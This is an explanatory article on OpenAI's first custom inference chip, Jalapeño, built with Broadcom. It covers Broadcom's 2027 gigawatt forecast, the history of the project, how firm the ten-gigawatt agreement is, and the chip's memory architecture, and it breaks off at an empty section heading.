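# OpenAI's first custom AI chip and Broadcom's plan to supply over a gigawatt of it in 2027

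## What did Broadcom say in March 2026, and what is a custom AI chip?

On March 4, 2026, Hock Tan, chief executive of the American semiconductor and software company Broadcom, told investors on a quarterly earnings call that OpenAI had become the sixth customer for Broadcom's custom AI chips. He expected OpenAI to be "deploying in volume their first-generation XPU in 2027", at over one gigawatt of computing capacity, according to *Broadcom CEO Explains $100B Chip Vision, Nvidia, VMware And Supply Chain Success* in the trade publication CRN. XPU is Broadcom's name for an AI processor that it develops for a single customer. In June 2026 the two companies unveiled OpenAI's XPU as Jalapeño, a chip for running language models. It is the first product of an agreement, announced in October 2025, to develop and deploy ten gigawatts of such hardware together.

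News reports shortened Tan's sentence, changing deployment in volume to shipping. Reuters' *Broadcom sees over $100 billion in AI chip sales by 2027* (2026) said Broadcom "aimed to ship OpenAI's first AI chip in 2027", and TrendForce's *Broadcom Reportedly Eyes $100B AI Chip Revenue in 2027* (2026) repeated this a day later. Broadcom ships a chip when it sends it to the customer, while OpenAI deploys the chip when it does useful work in a powered data center. "In volume" excludes the small batches that engineers use for testing. Broadcom shipped the first units in the summer of 2026, as Tan said on the September earnings call (transcript in StatementDog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*). A reader of the shortened version would think the project was ahead of plan, but under the plan Tan described, this was an ordinary early step. Whether the plan succeeds depends on how much capacity OpenAI has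 at work by the end of 2027.

Broadcom's expectation also depended on OpenAI and the companies that host its hardware, which have to find buildings and electricity for the chips Broadcom delivers.

### Accelerators, GPUs and custom chips

A language model is a very large collection of numbers called weights. Running the model mostly means multiplying those weights by numbers that represent the text and adding up the results. An ordinary computer's central processor can do this, but slowly, because it is designed mainly for long and varied sequences of instructions. An AI accelerator uses most of its area for circuits that do thousands of multiplications and additions at once.

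The most common kind of accelerator is the GPU, or graphics processing unit. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, a job that also breaks down into many identical calculations. Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD now sell data center versions to many kinds of buyers, so the same product has to suit a laboratory training a new model, a company using a model to answer customers' questions and a physicist simulating the weather.

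A custom accelerator is made for one customer, which can leave out whatever its own work does not need. But that customer bears the whole design cost and starts with very little software, whereas a buyer of Nvidia's chips can use code that others have written over many years. The industry calls a chip built for a particular purpose an ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit), and writers on AI use "ASIC" and "XPU" more or less interchangeably. Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) is the best-known example, and Meta has its own line, called MTIA. OpenAI wanted to cut costs and have an alternative to Nvidia's GPUs, according to a June 2026 Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

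On the March call, Tan said a model developer "cannot afford to have a chip that is just good enough", because it competes with other developers and with Nvidia, whose chips improve every generation. He added that many people can design a chip that works in a laboratory, but few can quickly make 100,000 of them with an acceptable share free of defects. This is a sales pitch for Broadcom, but the risk is real, because a custom chip has only one customer, which bears the whole loss if the chip is late or slow.

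"Custom" describes who gets the chip more than which models it can run. The servers and chips will be for OpenAI's use only, but Jalapeño also runs models from other developers. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an analysis for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, called it a mistake to think of the chip as specialized for OpenAI's models. They watched it run two Chinese models, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5, in OpenAI's laboratory.

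Jalapeño specializes in inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. Training creates the model by having it predict what comes next in enormous amounts of text, comparing its predictions with the actual text, and repeatedly adjusting its weights a little. This keeps thousands of chips working in step for weeks or months. During inference, the weights no longer change, and somebody is usually waiting for the answer. *OpenAI Jalapeño*, a commentary from the chip teardown firm TechInsights, points out that inference uses the same weights billions of times, so a design that avoids moving them around saves a great deal of power. Training and inference also need different networks and tolerate different delays, as OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), noted in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* when explaining why the company buys several kinds of hardware. A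 gigawatt of Jalapeño would therefore be used to answer requests, and OpenAI still needs other chips to train its models.

### Why capacity comes in gigawatts

A gigawatt is a billion watts, about the capacity of a conventional nuclear power plant, according to Fortune (2025). The ten gigawatts in the October 2025 agreement is about as much power as several million homes use, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

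The AI industry measures computing capacity in gigawatts because it is short of electricity, even though watts measure how fast a machine uses energy and not how much computing it does. Shan and colleagues write that data center power currently limits OpenAI more than budget or floor space does. A company can order more chips faster than it can get a larger grid connection, and each site's cooling and backup generators also limit how much power it can use. Some operators have installed gas turbines next to their buildings rather than wait for the utility. When a site's power is fixed and its chips can be replaced, it makes sense to measure the site by its power.

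Counting chips would also treat unlike chips as equivalent. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) lists a power rating of 700 watts for Jalapeño and 1,400 watts for Nvidia's GB300, so a thousand GB300s have twice the total power rating of a thousand Jalapeños.

A gigawatt has to power more than the chips themselves. In the system that Shan and colleagues describe, one rack holds 128 Jalapeño chips and a second rack beside it holds the ordinary processors that feed them. Together the two racks draw roughly 160 kilowatts, or 1,250 watts per chip. That is nearly double the chip's power rating, because the total includes the host processors, network switches and other equipment. Cooling the building takes additional power. Tan spoke of "compute capacity", which leaves unclear whether Broadcom's gigawatt covers only the racks or also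 the building around them.

### From architecture to working rack

Making an accelerator takes several companies, and news stories that speak of "OpenAI's chip" or "Broadcom's chip" compress a long chain of work.

The chain starts with the architecture, which determines how much of the chip goes to arithmetic and how much to memory and communication. Next comes the logic, a precise description in code of what every circuit does at each tick of the chip's clock. OpenAI did both steps, with a hardware group under Richard Ho. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report from an annual engineering conference, dates the first architectural concept to late 2024 and the final version of the logic to 2025.

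Broadcom's main job is physical implementation, which turns chip logic written as code into a physical layout. Engineers work out where billions of transistors go and how the wiring connects them, and check that signals arrive on time and that no part of the chip overheats. Broadcom does not typically design whole AI chips itself, Reuters explained in March. Its engineers help turn a customer's early design into a layout that a factory can produce. Broadcom also supplies circuits that it has refined over many earlier products, notably SerDes, which move data on and off a chip at very high speed. Meta, Amazon and Google have all gone to Broadcom or its competitor Marvell for this kind of help because the expertise is hard to build in-house.

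Broadcom's share of the work on Jalapeño is less clear than the division into stages suggests. In the June announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it had "designed the chip from scratch" and credited Broadcom with the implementation and the networking, but it also described the chip as "co-developed from initial design to manufacturing tape-out". Reuters described engineers from both companies designing it together. The safest reading is that OpenAI chose the architecture and Broadcom made it manufacturable, with frequent exchanges between the two because the architecture had to suit what the factory could make.

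Tape-out is when the finished design goes to the factory. Changes after this point are slow and expensive because the chip has to be manufactured again. Shan and colleagues date Jalapeño's tape-out to November 2025, about four months before Tan's statement. So in March 2026 Tan was forecasting production of a design that already existed, which is much safer than forecasting that a design will be ready.

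TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips to other firms' designs, fabricates the chip. Reuters reported in June that OpenAI had sent the design to TSMC, and TechInsights identifies the production process as TSMC's 3-nanometer generation. The figure is a label for the generation and no longer the size of anything on the chip. Shan and colleagues also name the variant used for the main piece of silicon, N3P. The factory builds up the circuits layer by layer on a round wafer, then cuts the wafer into individual dies. The first working chips are engineering samples, which the designers check for faults before they commit to large quantities.

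A bare die is of little use for AI because it cannot hold the weights of a large model. Packaging joins it to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor so data travels only a short distance. Jalapeño uses CoWoS, a TSMC packaging method that puts the processor and the memory stacks on one base. Each finished package carries 216 gibibytes of HBM4, the newest generation of this memory, according to ServeTheHome.

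The sources agree less on who makes that memory. Tan told Reuters in June that two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung Electronics, supply Broadcom with memory chips. Herald Business, a Korean newspaper, took this to mean that both supply the memory for Jalapeño, but in Reuters' wording Tan was describing Broadcom's purchases in general. Reports on this chip point only to Samsung. *Samsung to Supply HBM4 Chips for OpenAI's Custom Processor Project*, a wire story from before the unveiling, cited unnamed industry sources. Shan and colleagues, who had seen the chip, wrote that the memory was "likely" Samsung's, and in August TrendForce cited Korean media saying the same. TrendForce also noted in September that Samsung had signed a letter of intent with OpenAI in October 2025 to supply memory for its data centers. Samsung is very probably the main supplier, and there is little evidence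 that SK Hynix supplies a share.

Broadcom buys this memory and includes it in the finished product, so its role goes well beyond chip design. On the March call, Tan said Broadcom had secured wafers, high-bandwidth memory and substrates (the boards on which packages are built up) for 2026 through 2028, and he gave this secured supply as a reason for customers to stay. Broadcom's profit margins are lower on custom accelerators than on some of its other chips, such as network switches, because so much of the price covers memory made by other companies.

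Once the chips are packaged, Celestica, a Canadian electronics manufacturer, builds them into server systems. It also worked with OpenAI on the boards and racks. Each accelerator rack holds 16 trays of eight chips, plus the switches that let all 128 chips exchange data. Broadcom sells OpenAI the network as well as the processor, because those switches run on its Tomahawk 6.

The last step is installation. When the partnership began, the plan was for the racks to go to sites run by OpenAI or its cloud partners. The June announcement names Microsoft but not the "other partners", while Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI is working with neoclouds, younger companies that mainly rent out AI hardware. These operators provide the floor space, cooling and grid connection, and they keep the machines running. A chip counts toward the gigawatt in Tan's forecast only when they have done their part.

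### The six customers

Tan discussed all six customers on the March call and named Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Tan said only that shipments to customers four and five were strong and would more than double in 2027. CNBC guessed that these two are Fujitsu and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, according to TrendForce. The table compares Tan's March comments, as recorded by CRN, with the update on the September 2 call, from StatementDog's transcript.

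| Customer | Chip | March 4, 2026 | September 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | TPU | Strong growth in 2026, stronger demand from 2027; no figure in gigawatts | Tens of billions of dollars' worth a year for several years |
| Anthropic | TPU | 1 gigawatt in 2026, over 3 in 2027 | 1 gigawatt in 2026, another 5 in 2027 |
| Meta | MTIA | Multiple gigawatts in 2027 and beyond | 3 gigawatts through 2028 |
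| Customers four and five | Not named | Strong shipments in 2026, more than doubling in 2027 | Not covered in Tan's prepared remarks |
| OpenAI | Jalapeño | Over 1 gigawatt in 2027 | 1.3 gigawatts in 2027 |

OpenAI was the newest customer on the list and had the smallest figure of those given for 2027. Anthropic, its closest competitor, was due to take about three times as much, a multiple that had risen to nearly four by September. Anthropic's order is for TPUs, a Google-designed line already in its seventh generation, while OpenAI's depends on its first attempt at a custom chip. According to Reuters' sources, Anthropic was still only considering a chip of its own in the spring of 2026.

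Meta's place on the list was disputed. On the call, Tan contradicted analysts who had reported a slowdown there, saying that Meta's plans were "alive and well" and that Broadcom was already shipping. Five months later, Shan and colleagues still cited Meta and Microsoft as companies whose accelerator programs had not got off the ground, even though both had been working on them for much longer than OpenAI. Broadcom has an interest in saying Meta's program is healthy, and shipments alone would not prove that it is, since a company can take delivery of chips and never use them for much of its work.

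Based on these orders, Tan forecast more than $100 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2027. Broadcom had just reported $8.4 billion of this revenue for the quarter that ended on February 1, or about $34 billion a year at that pace, so the forecast implied roughly a tripling. Broadcom normally forecasts one quarter at a time, as the analyst Gil Luria of D.A. Davidson told Reuters, so a forecast for 2027 was unusual. In September the company raised the figure to about $115 billion.

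The $100 billion forecast covers more than accelerators. Tan defined it as "just chips", which includes network switches and signal processors but excludes complete racks. Networking made up a third of Broadcom's AI revenue in the quarter just ended, and Tan expected 40 percent in the next. The Standard's *Broadcom raises AI chip forecast as Big Tech keeps writing bigger checks* specified in September that the forecast is for Broadcom's fiscal year ending in October 2027. That year began in November 2026, so its revenue includes Jalapeño chips that Broadcom sells in December 2026 but not those it sells in December 2027.

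## How did OpenAI come to design a chip with Broadcom?

OpenAI's leaders first discussed getting special AI hardware of their own in 2017, when the organization was a nonprofit laboratory of 55 people. They returned to the idea around 2022, hired engineers who had built Google's TPUs, and were working with Broadcom by 2024. The companies announced their partnership on October 13, 2025. OpenAI declined to comment on the main press reports before then, so most of the early history comes from unnamed sources, along with some old emails made public through a lawsuit. The unnamed sources were right that OpenAI was developing a chip with Broadcom, but wrong about a $10 billion order that drew much of the attention.

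### Cerebras and the emails of 2017

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and resigned as its co-chair in 2018, later sued the company, and the dispute made years of internal emails public. OpenAI (2024) published one from July 12, 2017, in which Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, described what the lab needed to compete. He estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's research groups, had about 100,000 GPUs, compared with OpenAI's 600.

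Sutskever wanted 5,000 GPUs as soon as possible and also wanted to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". One candidate was a card with four AI chips, which someone whose name OpenAI has redacted said he could build in two years. Sutskever thought enough of these cards would let OpenAI nearly match Google. He thought far more highly of the design from Cerebras, a startup whose chip takes up a whole wafer. He wrote that if the design was real, exclusive access to it would put OpenAI far ahead of the competition.

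The next day Greg Brockman, another co-founder and now OpenAI's president, told a colleague that he and Musk had talked about a "reverse merger" with Cerebras. On July 21 he wrote to Musk that from 2018 OpenAI should be a for-profit company doing both AI research and hardware. Sutskever put merger terms on the agenda for one discussion and thought any purchase would go through Tesla, Musk's car company, according to emails quoted in DatacenterDynamics' *OpenAI considered teaming up with Tesla to buy big chip company Cerebras*. It is unclear how far the talks went, but they did not lead to a merger. OpenAI eventually became a customer instead, signing a $10 billion contract in January 2026 for 750 megawatts of Cerebras computing capacity through 2028, according to 杨's report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *Cerebras涨超10%，Altman称其是OpenAI的“密切合作伙伴”*.

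OpenAI published a selection of emails to weaken Musk's case, but the passages on hardware have little to do with that dispute, and there is no obvious reason to doubt them. In 2017 OpenAI wanted a better chip that its rivals could not get. When it returned to the subject, it was struggling to get enough chips of any kind.

### A shortage of GPUs and a team of 20

From 2020 OpenAI developed its models on a supercomputer that Microsoft had built with 10,000 Nvidia GPUs. By 2022 its leaders were discussing how to deal with the shortage and price of such chips, according to Reuters' *ChatGPT-owner OpenAI is exploring making its own AI chips* (2023). They could design a chip, work more closely with Nvidia and other chipmakers, or buy from more suppliers. OpenAI had even done due diligence on a company it might buy, which Reuters could not identify. Buying a chip designer can save time, as it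 did for Amazon, which bought Annapurna Labs in 2015. But OpenAI had not yet decided to go ahead. Industry veterans told Reuters that a custom chip could cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and the effort would likely take several years.

The possible savings were much larger. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, estimated that a ChatGPT query cost roughly 4 cents. Rasgon calculated that if ChatGPT grew to a tenth of the size of Google search, it would initially need about $48 billion worth of GPUs, then another $16 billion worth of chips every year. Cutting that yearly cost by just 3 percent would save $480 million, enough to pay for a program of the size the veterans described.

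OpenAI has not said when it decided to design a chip, but one clue is that by early 2024 at the latest it had hired Richard Ho, who had helped lead Google's custom chip program. Reuters' *OpenAI set to finalise first custom chip design this year* says he joined more than a year before February 2025. The first reports that OpenAI was talking to chip designers appeared in July 2024, according to DatacenterDynamics' *OpenAI building first custom AI inference chip with TSMC and Broadcom*.

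Reuters' *OpenAI builds first chip with Broadcom and TSMC, scales back foundry ambition* (2024) gave the first detailed account of the plan at the end of October. Ho's team then had about 20 people, including Thomas Norrie, another engineer from Google's TPU project, and had been working with Broadcom for months on an inference chip. OpenAI had also secured capacity at TSMC, through Broadcom, to make the chip in 2026, though Reuters' sources said the date could change.

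OpenAI had considered raising money for its own network of foundries, the factories that make chips, but dropped the idea, at least for the time being, because of the cost and time. A foundry owner has to pay for buildings and machinery years before producing the first saleable chip, and then has to keep them busy, while a chip designer can start with a few dozen engineers and rent everything else.

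Reuters' sources did not explain why OpenAI chose Broadcom, but the TSMC arrangement suggests part of the reason. With 20 engineers and no record in hardware, OpenAI would have had trouble getting manufacturing capacity on its own at TSMC, the world's most sought-after chip manufacturer, where Broadcom was already a large customer. Ho and Norrie's background may also have played a part, since they came from a chip program that relied on Broadcom.

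In the meantime, OpenAI avoided poaching engineers from Nvidia, its main supplier, because it wanted good relations and early access to the coming Blackwell chips, the same sources said.

### Almost finished in February 2025

Reuters reported on February 10, 2025, that Ho's team had doubled to 40 people and expected to finish the design within a few months. The next step, tape-out, typically costs tens of millions of dollars and takes about six months to produce a finished chip, which may not work. Reuters' industry sources said one version of a chip for a large program could cost $500 million, and the software and equipment around it could double that. OpenAI would have had to hire hundreds more engineers to match the breadth of Google's or Amazon's chip programs.

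But the chip did not tape out until November, nine months later. Reuters' sources may have been too optimistic, or the team may have changed the design.

Reports also differed on the chip's purpose. In October 2024 Reuters described a chip focused on inference. In February 2025 Reuters called it "training-focused", but added that it could both train and run models and that OpenAI would use it mainly to run them. In September, IEEE Techblog's *OpenAI and Broadcom in $10B deal to make custom AI chips* (2025), a digest of newspaper reports, still described a chip "for use in model training". The chip OpenAI unveiled in 2026 is for inference, as Reuters first reported.

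In February, people inside OpenAI regarded the chip as a way to strengthen the company's position in negotiations with other suppliers. A buyer with an alternative can bargain harder, even if it keeps buying most of its chips from the same supplier. They also expected the first chip to have only a limited role in OpenAI's infrastructure, but eight months later OpenAI and Broadcom announced plans for ten gigawatts of custom chips.

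The two plans differ partly because the first was for one chip and the second was for a program running to the end of 2029. Ho's engineers already meant to follow the first chip with more advanced ones. OpenAI had also come to want more computing power. In August 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company planned to double its computing fleet within five months because of demand for its new model, GPT-5.

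### Who placed the $10 billion order?

On September 4, 2025, Tan told investors that Broadcom had gained a fourth customer for its custom chips. The customer had ordered more than $10 billion worth of AI racks, and Broadcom would begin shipping to it "pretty strongly" in 2026. Tan did not name the customer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI to mass-produce custom AI chips with Broadcom*, the Financial Times reported the same day that OpenAI would start mass-producing a chip with Broadcom in 2026, and several sources told the newspaper that OpenAI was the new customer.

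Both companies declined to comment to the Financial Times. Reuters repeated the story in *OpenAI set to start mass production of its own AI chips* but said it could not immediately verify it. Tom's Hardware said in *OpenAI widely thought to be Broadcom's mystery $10 billion custom AI processor* that the order could amount to several million processors. The trade publication The Next Platform also took OpenAI to be the customer and linked the order to "Titan", the name then circulating for OpenAI's rumored chip.

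The Financial Times' sources were right that OpenAI and Broadcom were making a chip, which Reuters had reported almost a year earlier, but that did not mean this order was for that chip. In hindsight, the timing fits badly, because the unnamed customer placed a production order for complete racks two months before OpenAI's design was due to reach the factory.

Charlie Kawwas, the head of Broadcom's chip business, addressed the rumor on October 13 in a joint television interview with Brockman. He said he would love to take a $10 billion purchase order from Brockman, but added, "He has not given me that PO yet." Most of the press, including CNBC's *Broadcom's chip president says mystery $10 billion customer isn't OpenAI* (2025), treated this as a denial. The Next Platform's *Broadcom Goes Wide With AI Systems And Takes On The ODMs* pointed out that Kawwas had not strictly answered the question,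 because he had said only that OpenAI had not sent him a purchase order of that size.

On December 11, 2025, Tan told investors that the $10 billion order was from Anthropic, for racks of Ironwood, Google's latest TPU. He said Anthropic had since ordered another $11 billion worth for delivery in late 2026, according to AlphaStreet's *Broadcom Inc (AVGO) Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). Tan was speaking on the record about his own company's orders, which is far better evidence than the unnamed sources of September. The $10 billion order therefore has no bearing on the price, quantity or schedule of OpenAI's chip, and articles from that autumn that use it to draw conclusions about the chip are wrong.

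On that December call, Tan announced a fifth customer, with a $1 billion order for delivery in late 2026. Two analysts asked whether this one was OpenAI, and Tan declined to answer either of them. It was almost certainly another company, because Tan listed OpenAI as the sixth customer in March 2026.

### The agreement of October 13, 2025

Kawwas and Brockman were on television that October day because their companies had just announced the ten-gigawatt agreement. OpenAI would design the accelerators and the systems around them, and the two companies would develop and deploy them together. They planned to install the first racks in the second half of 2026 and the last by the end of 2029.

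Broadcom would also supply all the networking, based on Ethernet, the standard that most office and data center networks already use. An AI system has a scale-up network, which connects the chips in a group closely enough to work on a single model together, and a scale-out network, which connects many such groups. Nvidia sells its own technologies for both, NVLink for scale-up and InfiniBand for scale-out. Because OpenAI's system would use Ethernet for both, Broadcom could present the deal as an endorsement of Ethernet over Nvidia's networks.

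OpenAI (2025) announced that it and Broadcom had "long-standing agreements" on developing and supplying the accelerators, and had now signed a term sheet for deploying racks that contained them. A term sheet summarizes the main points of a deal. Companies usually sign one before they negotiate the full contract, and much of it is often not binding.

News reports tended to describe the agreement as a purchase. Bass and Ghaffary (2025) wrote in *OpenAI-Broadcom agreement sends shares of chipmaker soaring* that OpenAI had "agreed to buy" Broadcom's custom chips and networking equipment. But the announcement contained no order and no penalty for taking less than ten gigawatts. The companies disclosed no financial terms, and it was not clear how OpenAI would pay, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI taps Broadcom to build its first AI processor*. Still, Broadcom's shares rose by more than 9 percent that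 day, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI partners with Broadcom to deploy 10 gigawatts of AI hardware* (2025).

OpenAI's leaders gave two reasons for the project. Altman called the partnership a critical step in building the infrastructure that AI needs, and said that OpenAI's own accelerators would add to the capacity its other partners were building. Those partners included Nvidia and AMD, with which OpenAI had announced deals in the preceding weeks. Brockman said that by building its own chip, OpenAI could put what it had learned from creating models "directly into the hardware". A company that trains a model knows before any outside chipmaker which calculations the model will repeat most often and how much data they have to move.

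Neither man mentioned saving money or bargaining with Nvidia in the announcement, though Reuters' sources had given both as motives. OpenAI still needed large numbers of Nvidia's chips, so it probably saw little to gain from presenting the project as a threat to Nvidia. The public and private reasons are compatible, because a chip fitted closely to OpenAI's models should be cheaper to run, and a better chip would give OpenAI more bargaining power.

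### How firm was the plan in December 2025?

Two months after the announcement, Tan lowered expectations on timing and commitment. On the December call, Ben Reitzes, an analyst at Melius Research, asked about a contract that was supposed to start in the second half of 2026. Tan replied that the ten gigawatts were "more like '27, '28, '29" and that Broadcom did not expect much in 2026.

This did not quite contradict the October announcement, which had set the second half of 2026 only as a target for starting deployment, so a few racks at the end of the year would still have met it. But a forecast that spread the ten gigawatts evenly from mid-2026 to the end of 2029 now had to fit nearly all of it into the last three years, an average of more than three gigawatts a year.

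Tan also described the ten gigawatts as "an agreement and alignment of where we're headed", which is a weak phrase for a deal the press had reported as a purchase. Christopher Rolland of the trading firm Susquehanna asked him whether it was a general agreement and therefore not binding, perhaps like OpenAI's agreements with Nvidia and AMD. Tan did not say yes or no, but repeated that the companies had agreed "to be aligned on developing 10 gigawatts" between 2027 and 2029.

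He then separated this from the work on the chip itself. The custom accelerator was at "a very advanced stage", he said, and would have "a committed element". So as of December 2025, OpenAI would commit at least some money to the chip program, and the two companies shared a much larger ambition for the years after it. Tan did not say how much OpenAI had committed to buy, or whether it had signed for any.

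Broadcom's order book supports this reading. Tan said the company had about $73 billion in AI orders from all its customers, to be delivered over the following 18 months. The Next Platform had roughly estimated that the full ten gigawatts would bring Broadcom between $160 billion and $200 billion. Even half that amount would have exceeded Broadcom's total AI orders, so most of the ten gigawatts cannot have been on order.

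Three months later, Tan forecast a gigawatt for 2027, about a tenth of the announced total. He did not say how much of that OpenAI was obliged to buy.

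## What is Jalapeño for, and how does it work?

The gigawatt that Tan forecast for 2027 is meant for inference in OpenAI's own products. OpenAI based the design on its experience of serving ChatGPT, its coding agent Codex and its API, through which other companies' software uses its models. It also had future agents in mind, models that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. OpenAI focused the design on moving data, because a chip that generates text often spends more time waiting for numbers from memory than calculating with them.

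### Lower costs and shorter waits

Ho told Lorica (2026) in *Inside OpenAI's First Chip* that the project began when Altman and Brockman decided that infrastructure would set AI companies apart. They wanted to lower the cost of inference and had talked with many startups before approaching Ho.

At Hot Chips, a chip industry conference, in August 2026, OpenAI's engineers judged the design by how long the last token of an answer takes to arrive and how many tokens the chip produces per joule of energy, according to ServeTheHome. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. A watt is one joule per second, so tokens per joule also determines how much text a site with a fixed power supply can produce each second.

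Waiting time matters more for agents than for chat. People read about four or five words a second, so they gain little from a chatbot that writes much faster than that. An agent has to finish each step before it starts the next, so the delays add up. For a task with 50 steps of 500 tokens each, the writing would take more than four minutes at 100 tokens a second and 50 seconds at 500 tokens a second.

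Chip designers usually have to trade this speed against throughput, the total text a system produces per second for all its users. OpenAI said in June that it wanted Jalapeño to match the throughput of leading accelerators while bringing latency, the time one user waits, closer to that of the fastest specialized systems.

In August 2026 OpenAI had no plans to offer Jalapeño to others, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). Ho said the company needed so many of the chips that "we can't imagine when we would be able to" sell any. A month later OpenAI did not rule out a broader rollout but expected to have its "hands full" for "a good long time", according to Roach (2026) in *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI’s internal use*. For now, outsiders can use the chip only when OpenAI happens to run their requests on it.

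Even some of OpenAI's own models may never move to Jalapeño. TechInsights points out that business customers tend to build their software around one model and expect it to stay available. The firm expects OpenAI to put new or heavily used models on Jalapeño, where the savings are clear, and to leave existing ones on their current hardware.

### Models from other developers

OpenAI's formal announcement in June said Jalapeño would work with all large language models, and Ho called it "a very general purpose device" tuned for them, according to HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip*. Shan and colleagues trace the mistaken idea that the chip is specialized for OpenAI's models to a few offhand comments from the company, which much of the press repeated.

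The tests in OpenAI's laboratory support the broader description. Jalapeño ran the two Chinese models and GPT-OSS 120B, whose weights OpenAI has published, although OpenAI had not designed the chip around any of the three. DeepSeek R1 uses an unusual method of looking back at earlier text, called multi-head latent attention, for which OpenAI had no code of its own until it prepared this test. Shan and colleagues confirmed that the models scored as well on Jalapeño as on Nvidia's chips when given a set of school mathematics problems. A chip can gain speed by rounding its numbers too coarsely, and this check would probably have exposed any serious errors that resulted.

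Running a new model still requires engineers, or an AI system, to write new kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the chip. OpenAI needed up to two months to get the three models running fast. All three are transformers, the standard design for language models, and use a "mixture of experts", which activates only part of the model for each token. Good results on them are therefore weak evidence of how well the chip would run a future model with a very different structure.

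OpenAI also reported that Jalapeño's lead over other chips was larger on OpenAI's most advanced models, but it published no figures for them. If this claim is right, the chip runs other developers' models well but suits OpenAI's best.

### From prompt to answer

A model answers a request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it reads the prompt. All of the prompt's tokens are available at the start, so the chip can process thousands of them together. It fetches each block of weights from memory once and multiplies it by the numbers for every token. Because each fetch requires so much arithmetic, the chip's arithmetic speed limits how fast prefill runs.

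During prefill, the model also stores a set of numbers for each token, which it uses to generate later tokens. This store is called the KV (key-value) cache. Without it, the model would have to process the whole text again for every new token.

In the second phase, decode, the model writes the answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the ones before it, so every new token takes another pass through all the model's layers, and each pass needs the weights again. The processor has room for only a small fraction of the weights, so it has to fetch them from the high-bandwidth memory each time. If only one person is using the system, the chip does just one multiplication and one addition with each weight it fetches, so its multipliers are idle most of the time.

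Operators reduce this waste by serving many users in a batch, so that one fetch of the weights produces a token for each of them. But the chip must still read each user's KV cache separately, and a larger batch usually makes each user wait longer for the next token.

Another remedy is speculative decoding. A small draft model quickly guesses the next several tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass, much as it processes a prompt. It keeps the guesses that come before the first wrong one. In the version OpenAI illustrated at Hot Chips, seven runs of the draft model and one pass of the large model produce up to eight tokens. The draft model creates a third kind of work for the chip, which requires little arithmetic per run but very quick responses.

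### The specifications

OpenAI published Jalapeño's main specifications at Hot Chips. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* adds the speed for eight-bit numbers. A petaflop is a million billion calculations per second. The figures for a rack and for a pod of 16 racks are multiples of those for one chip.

| | One chip | Rack of 128 chips | Pod of 2,048 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM4 memory | 216 GiB | 27 TiB | 432 TiB |
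| Memory bandwidth | 15.4 TB/s | 1,970 TB/s | 31,500 TB/s |
| Peak arithmetic, 4-bit (MXFP4) | 13.4 petaflops | 1,715 petaflops | 27,400 petaflops |
| Peak arithmetic, 8-bit (MXFP8) | 3.4 petaflops | 435 petaflops | 6,960 petaflops |
| Power rating, chips only | 700 W | 90 kW | 1.4 MW |

The chip has 216 gibibytes (GiB) of memory, or about 232 billion bytes. Many reports write this as 216 GB, but a gibibyte is 7 percent larger than a gigabyte.

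MXFP4 stores each number in four bits and MXFP8 in eight, and both give each small block of numbers a shared scaling factor. Four bits allow only 16 values, so the rounding is coarse. But four-bit weights take up half as much memory as eight-bit ones, and the chip can read them in half the time. Jalapeño also calculates about four times as fast with four-bit numbers, although they are only half as long, which suggests that OpenAI expects to run its models largely in four bits.

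These are peak figures, and some describe a later version of the chip than the one OpenAI tested. Shan and colleagues attribute the 13.4 petaflops to a revision, B0, which TSMC was still manufacturing in August, while the published speed tests used the first version, A0. Tom's Hardware reported that the laboratory chips ran at 1.70 gigahertz and that OpenAI planned to raise this to 1.80. Power consumption in the tests stayed at or below 550 watts, which is lower than the chip's rating.

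### Sixty-four slices of memory

OpenAI divided the processor into 64 core slices and paired each with its own slice of the HBM. If the HBM is divided evenly, each core slice has about 3.4 gibibytes and can read it at 240 gigabytes a second.

On a GPU, any core can read any part of the memory. This is convenient for programmers, but the cores' requests compete for the same caches and wiring, so read times can vary. GPUs hide the delays by giving each core other work in the meantime. This works well for a large batch of users, but a small batch does not provide enough other work.

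A Jalapeño core slice reads its own memory over a short path, with little competition from the other 63 slices, so the time each read takes is more predictable. This matters because each layer of a model needs the finished result of the layer before it, so all the cores have to wait for the slowest. A full rack contains 8,192 core slices. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a slow read in a given layer, about eight would be slow in each layer on average, and the rack would nearly always be waiting for at least one of them.

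The arrangement depends on software that cuts each large table of weights into pieces and stores each piece beside the core slice that will use it, along with the matching part of the KV cache. The core slices multiply their pieces at the same time, then combine the partial results over a dedicated on-chip network. A second network carries less regular traffic and connects the cores to other chips.

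Each core has a grid of multipliers that holds a set of weights in place while the numbers for different tokens flow through it. Google's TPU uses the same arrangement, called a systolic array. Shan and colleagues report that Jalapeño can work with smaller tables than the TPU. A large grid leaves some multipliers idle when a model's tables do not fill it neatly, so this flexibility helps with small batches and with models that OpenAI did not design.

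In return, OpenAI accepted less certainty about when data reaches the core. On most accelerators, the program states exactly when to copy data from memory into the core. Jalapeño's cores instead have a cache and depend on requesting data before they need it, which is called prefetching. If a request goes out too late, the core stalls. Shan and colleagues consider this approach less predictable and harder for programmers to reason about, and OpenAI relies on Codex to find prefetching patterns that work. The separate memory slices reduce delays when cores compete, but good performance still depends on well-tuned code.

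### Two networks for two kinds of traffic

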